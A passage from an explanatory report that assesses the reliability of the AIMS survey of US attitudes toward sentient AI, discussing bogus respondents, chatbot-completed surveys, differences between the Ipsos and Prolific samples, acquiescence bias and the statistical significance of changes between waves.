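The correlations could arise because fear weakens concern for AI, or because people who already care about AI find it less frightening. A general liking for technology might also raise trust and concern while lowering fear. In that case, frightening news would not necessarily reduce anyone's concern. The second cluster, which includes trust, admiration and excitement, looks a lot like liking AI.

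Acquiescence bias would have the opposite effect. People who tend to agree with survey statements would score high on both fear and concern, which would hide part of a real trade-off between the two and might even explain why none appeared in 2021.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023. Over the same period, agreement that sentient AI deserves respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%, and support for including it in the moral circle fell from 48.3% to 44.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI did not fall, and concern for animal-like companion robots rose significantly.

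In the 2024 comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, the Prolific group felt less threatened by AI than the main sample but also showed less moral concern for it. If fear were the main thing limiting moral concern, the less fearful group should have shown more. The groups differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation. Pauketat and colleagues call for experiments. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign people to read about AI risks or an unrelated topic, then ask both groups how people should treat sentient AI.

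### Other surveys on AI rights

The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues found a similar mix of sympathy and reluctance. More people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both the public and the AI researchers surveyed were divided over whether anyone should create such systems.

In an earlier study, Lima and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 online users about eleven rights that future AI and robots might have. Respondents opposed most of them but favoured a right against cruel treatment. The researchers then told some participants about non-human entities that already have legal rights, or corrected common misconceptions about such rights. Both approaches increased support for AI rights, so support for legal rights in AIMS may be low partly because the idea is unfamiliar.

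## How far can the figures be trusted?

Little independent criticism of AIMS seems to have been published. Most of the evidence about the survey's accuracy comes from research on other online polls and from the AIMS team's own reports. Fake respondents, an unrepresentative panel or a leading question can each cause a larger error than the quoted margin of ±3 points.

### Bogus respondents

Anyone can join an opt-in panel and earn a small reward for each survey, so some people rush through as many as they can without trying to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested for this in November 2024. Pew surveyed 11,114 adults from an opt-in source and included four questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes. One in ten said they had visited the International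 Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. In total, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

Some of these people say yes to most questions. In Pew's survey, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. The share was 10% among people who gave their age as 18 to 29 and 13% among those who said they were Hispanic. Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are careless, because bogus respondents often falsely claim to belong to these groups. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling.

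Online opt-in polls are least reliable when they measure rare opinions. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* discusses a 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel in January 2024, 3% of that age group agreed.

Nobody appears to have tested AIMS for this problem, so any estimate of its effect is an inference. The figure most at risk is the 18.8% who said in 2023 that sentient AI already exists. Suppose that 7% of the AIMS sample said yes to everything, as in Pew's survey. Without them, the figure would be:

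$$\frac{18.8 - 7}{100 - 7} \approx 12.7\%$$

The adjustment would remove about a third of the apparent belief in sentient AI. It would lower support for legal rights from 37.7% to 33.0%, while support for a ban on sentient AI would fall only from 61.5% to 58.6%.

The age gap in belief would shrink too, but probably not vanish. If 10% of the youngest AIMS respondents said yes to everything, about 17% of the others in that group would still believe that sentient AI exists, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 and over. These calculations cover only people who say yes to everything, but people who click at random also inflate the percentages for rare answers.

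People who say yes regardless of the question pass the AIMS attention check, but the 2023 supplement contains items more like Pew's traps. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether people had heard of various AI companies, systems and terms, three of which were made up: "Talos Systems", "Amari" and "singular classifier". Some honest people will wrongly think they recognise one of these, but anyone who claims to know all three is suspect. The data are public, so a researcher could remove those people and see how far belief in sentient AI falls.

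### Chatbots that take surveys

Survey researchers also worry that chatbots are filling in questionnaires. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study by Andrew Gordon and colleagues. Prolific funded the study and employs Gordon. His team checked about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The figure was about 16% among 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

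The team used Prolific's own detection tool. In a trial, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by humans. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. The study also included only participants with high approval ratings, who may be less likely to use a chatbot.

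Answers generated by chatbots probably had little effect on the AIMS results published so far. In Pew's survey, which ran at about the same time as the newest published AIMS wave, about 1% of written answers looked AI-generated, although Mercer notes that subtler ones may have escaped detection. Chatbots are much more capable now, so the risk is greater for later waves.

### Two samples, two sets of answers

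The most direct evidence about the AIMS sample comes from the 2024 comparison between the team's usual panels, which it calls the Ipsos sample, and Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 82% of the questions. With samples this large, even small differences can be significant, but some of these were substantial:

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
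| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot/AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have no religion, or are agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

The nine-point gap on the ban is three times the usual margin of error. The weighting may account for some of it, because the researchers matched the Ipsos sample to the census on six traits but the Prolific sample only on age, sex and race or ethnicity. In the Prolific sample, 6% of respondents reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with at least 39% in both the Ipsos sample and the census figures, and the weights did not correct this.

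Pauketat and colleagues then tested how much of the gap comes from differences in who the respondents were. They used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how strongly each measured trait is associated with an attitude and multiplies that by how much the two samples differ on the trait. The sum of these products is the "explained" part of the gap.

On the AI Moral Concern index, which runs from 1 to 5, the Ipsos average was 2.94 and the Prolific average was 2.51. The measured traits explained only 4.3% of this 0.43-point gap, or about 0.02 points. Some traits would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. For example, Prolific users read and watch more about AI, and people who do so tend to show more moral concern for it, so this trait alone would have made the Prolific average slightly higher.

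Adjusting for the measured traits therefore can't make the Prolific answers match the Ipsos ones. Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as the benchmark because it resembles the population more closely, but its answers could still be wrong. Neither sample is random, and people on a panel that matches the census can still answer carelessly.

Some Ipsos respondents may have agreed with statements and dragged sliders to the right whatever the question. That would explain why the Ipsos sample had higher averages on all six indices that the researchers compared, including both moral concern for AI and fear of it. It can't explain all the differences, though, because it would also have raised the share who said AI could ever be sentient, and that share was lower in the Ipsos sample (35%) than on Prolific (41%). Prolific users have more experience with AI and may have firmer views about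 what it can do.

A staff researcher at Prolific has publicly discussed the comparison and the unknown biases in online samples. Asked by a reader about cost, a member of the AIMS team declined to say that either sample was better, but estimated that Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and may take about twice as long. Putting a few AIMS questions to a randomly recruited panel would be a better test than comparing two opt-in samples. For now, 11% to 17% is a fairer estimate than either number alone of the share of the US public who believed in 2024 that sentient AI already existed, and the true figure could be outside that range.

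### Unfamiliar statements and the habit of agreeing

Many AIMS questions are agree-disagree statements. Pew Research Center advises caution with this format because people tend to agree when they are confused or have no opinion. The format is therefore risky for unfamiliar subjects such as the moral circle or a machine's consent. Some people without a view will pick an answer even though AIMS offers a "no opinion" option.

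The order of the answers may add to the problem, because "strongly agree" comes first. Pew Research Center randomised the order of the answers to 13 questions in its 2024 survey and found that people chose an answer more often when it came first, by about seven percentage points on average. Removing people who failed the trap questions cut this to about three points. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in AIMS, but it would raise agreement.

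*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 65.9% support in a "reversed version" of the question. This sounds as if about two thirds supported a pause and about two thirds supported the opposite, which could easily give the wrong impression of how much people agree out of habit.

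Pauketat and colleagues published the full wording of both questions, which asked whether people supported or opposed a pause. The first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing risks to society and humanity. The second mentioned critics who argued that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits. The 65.9% figure therefore measures support for a pause among people who had just read an argument against it.

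Support for a pause barely depended on which side's argument people read. But this comparison can't reveal acquiescence bias, because someone who always chooses "support" would back the pause both times. The two figures may also be close partly because respondents wanted to give consistent answers.

The supplement has a better test, a pair of opposite statements about government regulation to slow AI down. On one, 71.0% agreed that they support it. If people had answered consistently, about 29% would have agreed with the other, that they oppose it, but more than a third did. Averaging the 71.0% with the share who rejected the opposing statement gives support of no more than about 69%. People's tendency to agree with statements therefore seems to have inflated the result only slightly on this topic.

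The wording of questions could matter more for sentient AI than for regulation, because sentient AI is a less familiar subject. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically vary the wording, because they were worried about the survey's length. They also acknowledge that not naming particular systems made many questions abstract.

The team guards against confusion mainly by repeating its definitions throughout the survey. It also asks about similar beliefs in several formats, so that no conclusion has to rest on one question. It repeated some questions from the polling company YouGov as well. In the AIMS survey, 69.1% supported a pause, compared with 69% in YouGov's poll, while 51.5% were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 46%. However, YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the two polls could have the same biases.

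### What changed between 2021 and 2023?

The team has published two different accounts of how opinion changed after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat and colleagues found nine significant changes among 93 comparisons in their 2023 report. Anthis and colleagues later applied a different statistical model to the same two waves and described at least 20 changes. These included increases in all four mental capacities rated and in moral concern for ten of eleven kinds of AI.

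Both analyses correct for the number of comparisons. With 93 comparisons and the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, about five would look significant even if nothing had changed. A false discovery rate correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported as significant. Anthis and colleagues set the limit at 0.1, or about one in ten.

Their paper also gives the standard error of each average, which makes a simple check possible. Dividing the change between two waves by its standard error gives a test statistic, and from that a p-value. For the four mental capacities, the results are:

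| Capacity of current AI | Change, 2021 to 2023 | p from the standard errors | p in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | +4.4 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Being rational | +2.4 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Experiencing emotions | +2.5 | 0.048 | below 0.001 |
| Having feelings | +2.8 | 0.027 | below 0.001 |

Only the increase for analytical thinking is clear by this check. The other three are borderline and might not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The 2023 report also singles out analytical thinking. Anthis and colleagues may have handled the survey weights differently or included other variables in their model, and their public code should show which.

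The age targets are another reason for caution. The team weighted the 2021 sample to a population in which 45% of adults were 55 or older, but the target for 2023 was 39%. The US population can't have become that much younger in under two years, so the two targets probably come from different definitions or one of them is wrong. Older people see less mind in AI, so giving them too much weight in 2021 would exaggerate the later increase. The effect is probably small, since applying the 2021 age targets to the 2023 answers would lower the share who say sentient AI exists only from 18.8% to about 18.0%.

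Anthis and colleagues also say that moral concern for AI rose significantly, but this is true only of the slider ratings for particular kinds of AI. Agreement did not change significantly for any of the general statements about how to treat sentient AI, and if anything it fell for the statement that sentient AI deserves respect.

The 2024 figures suggest that some of the increases didn't continue. Averaging the scores for the four mental capacities gives 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues give an Ipsos average of 45.6 for 2024. The average for moral concern was about 2.95 in 2023 and 2.94 in 2024. Small differences mean little because the 2024 averages are unweighted and the earlier ones are weighted, but neither measure shows a steady rise.

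Support for a ban on sentient AI, by contrast, was higher again in 2024. Anthis and colleagues report that the increase from 2021 to 2023 had a p-value of 0.046 before correction and 0.1005 after it, just above the significance threshold of 0.1. Such a small difference from the threshold is no reason to think that opinion stayed the same.
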